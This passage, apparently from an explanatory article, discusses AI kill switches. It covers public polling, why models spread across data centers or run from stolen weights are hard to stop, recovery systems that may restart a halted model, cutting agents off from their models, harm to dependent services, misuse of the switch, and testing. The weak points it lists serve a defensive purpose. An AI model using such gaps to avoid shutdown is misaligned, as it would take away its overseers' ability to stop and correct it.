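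Polls show public support for some kind of control over AI. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites another poll in which half of American adults wanted a pause in AI development. The 86% may overstate support for an actual shutdown, since people can favor an off switch in general without being willing to lose a service they use.

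### Stopping a model that runs in many places

The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. One reason it gives is that AI systems run in many data centers around the world, so they can't be shut off from a single place. The data centers also have backup systems that keep work going through a power cut.

These are good reasons not to rely on cutting the power, but they matter less when a company runs its own model, because it can refuse new requests and stop its software everywhere, much as an exchange can halt trading without unplugging anyone's computer. Backups help only if they follow the same stop order. An automatic recovery system that treats a stopped server as a fault may restart the model, so engineers have to connect the recovery system to the switch as well.

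Anyone who has downloaded or stolen an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it on their own computers, where the company that made it cannot shut it down. Some experts have therefore suggested building an off switch into the chips that run AI models. The Indian Express notes that this could take years, and older chips would still work without it.

Stopping the agent itself may not be enough either, because an agent often runs on one organization's computer while the model that chooses its actions runs on another's. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, published interim advice on August 20. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the advice tells organizations to run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, and to be able to "pull the plug" on them immediately. Gulf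 News explains that this may mean blocking an agent's network access and cutting its connection to the model, not just ending its program.

Even then, actions the agent has already started may continue. If it has sent a payment instruction to a bank, the bank may still make the payment after the agent has stopped. Before it is safe to restart, somebody has to find and cancel such instructions and check any records the agent changed. Knight had a similar job getting rid of its unwanted shares, but a broker has a list of its trades, while a company may not know everything its agents have done.

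### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown can also harm people who did nothing wrong. In a TechRadar article on kill switches, a software executive argues that large organizations may use thousands of connected AI models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent would. He recommends tracking what each agent can reach, so that staff can cut off one without affecting the rest.

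His argument is strongest against an order to close a whole data center, which might also run a hospital's records or a bank's payments. It is weaker against the federal bill, which requires the government to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether services could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may have the same fault, though, because developers often build new models from older ones. A hospital that relies on AI would be safer with a different company's model as a backup, or a way to do the work by hand.

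The executive also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep assessing risks, and that it does not mention a red button for these models. But Article 14 of the Act requires a stop button or similar control for high-risk systems. Continuous checks and a stop control serve different purposes, and a company can use both.

### Misuse of the switch

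An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could shut down a model that millions of people use, or threaten to. Companies can reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, as armed forces do for a missile launch, but that would slow the response to a real emergency. A better arrangement might let one person pause a single agent and require two to shut down a whole service. Attackers could still trigger a pause by faking signs of danger, so staff would need to be able to restart safely.

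A government could also misuse the power, for example by ordering a company it disliked to shut down. The federal bill limits this risk by defining incidents and requiring a report to Congress, but the secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, and a court may take weeks to review the decision. Such misuse is a realistic concern, since a judge in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon found one of the government's actions against the company illegal. Letting a court suspend a doubtful order within a day or two would give companies more protection without delaying the first response.

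Only testing can show whether these switches work. The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and lets officials check that a company has obeyed an order, but it does not require regular drills. Users would notice the interruption if a company ran a drill on a popular service. Companies could instead test the switch on one part of the system at a time, measure how long it takes to stop every agent, and check that nothing restarts by itself.
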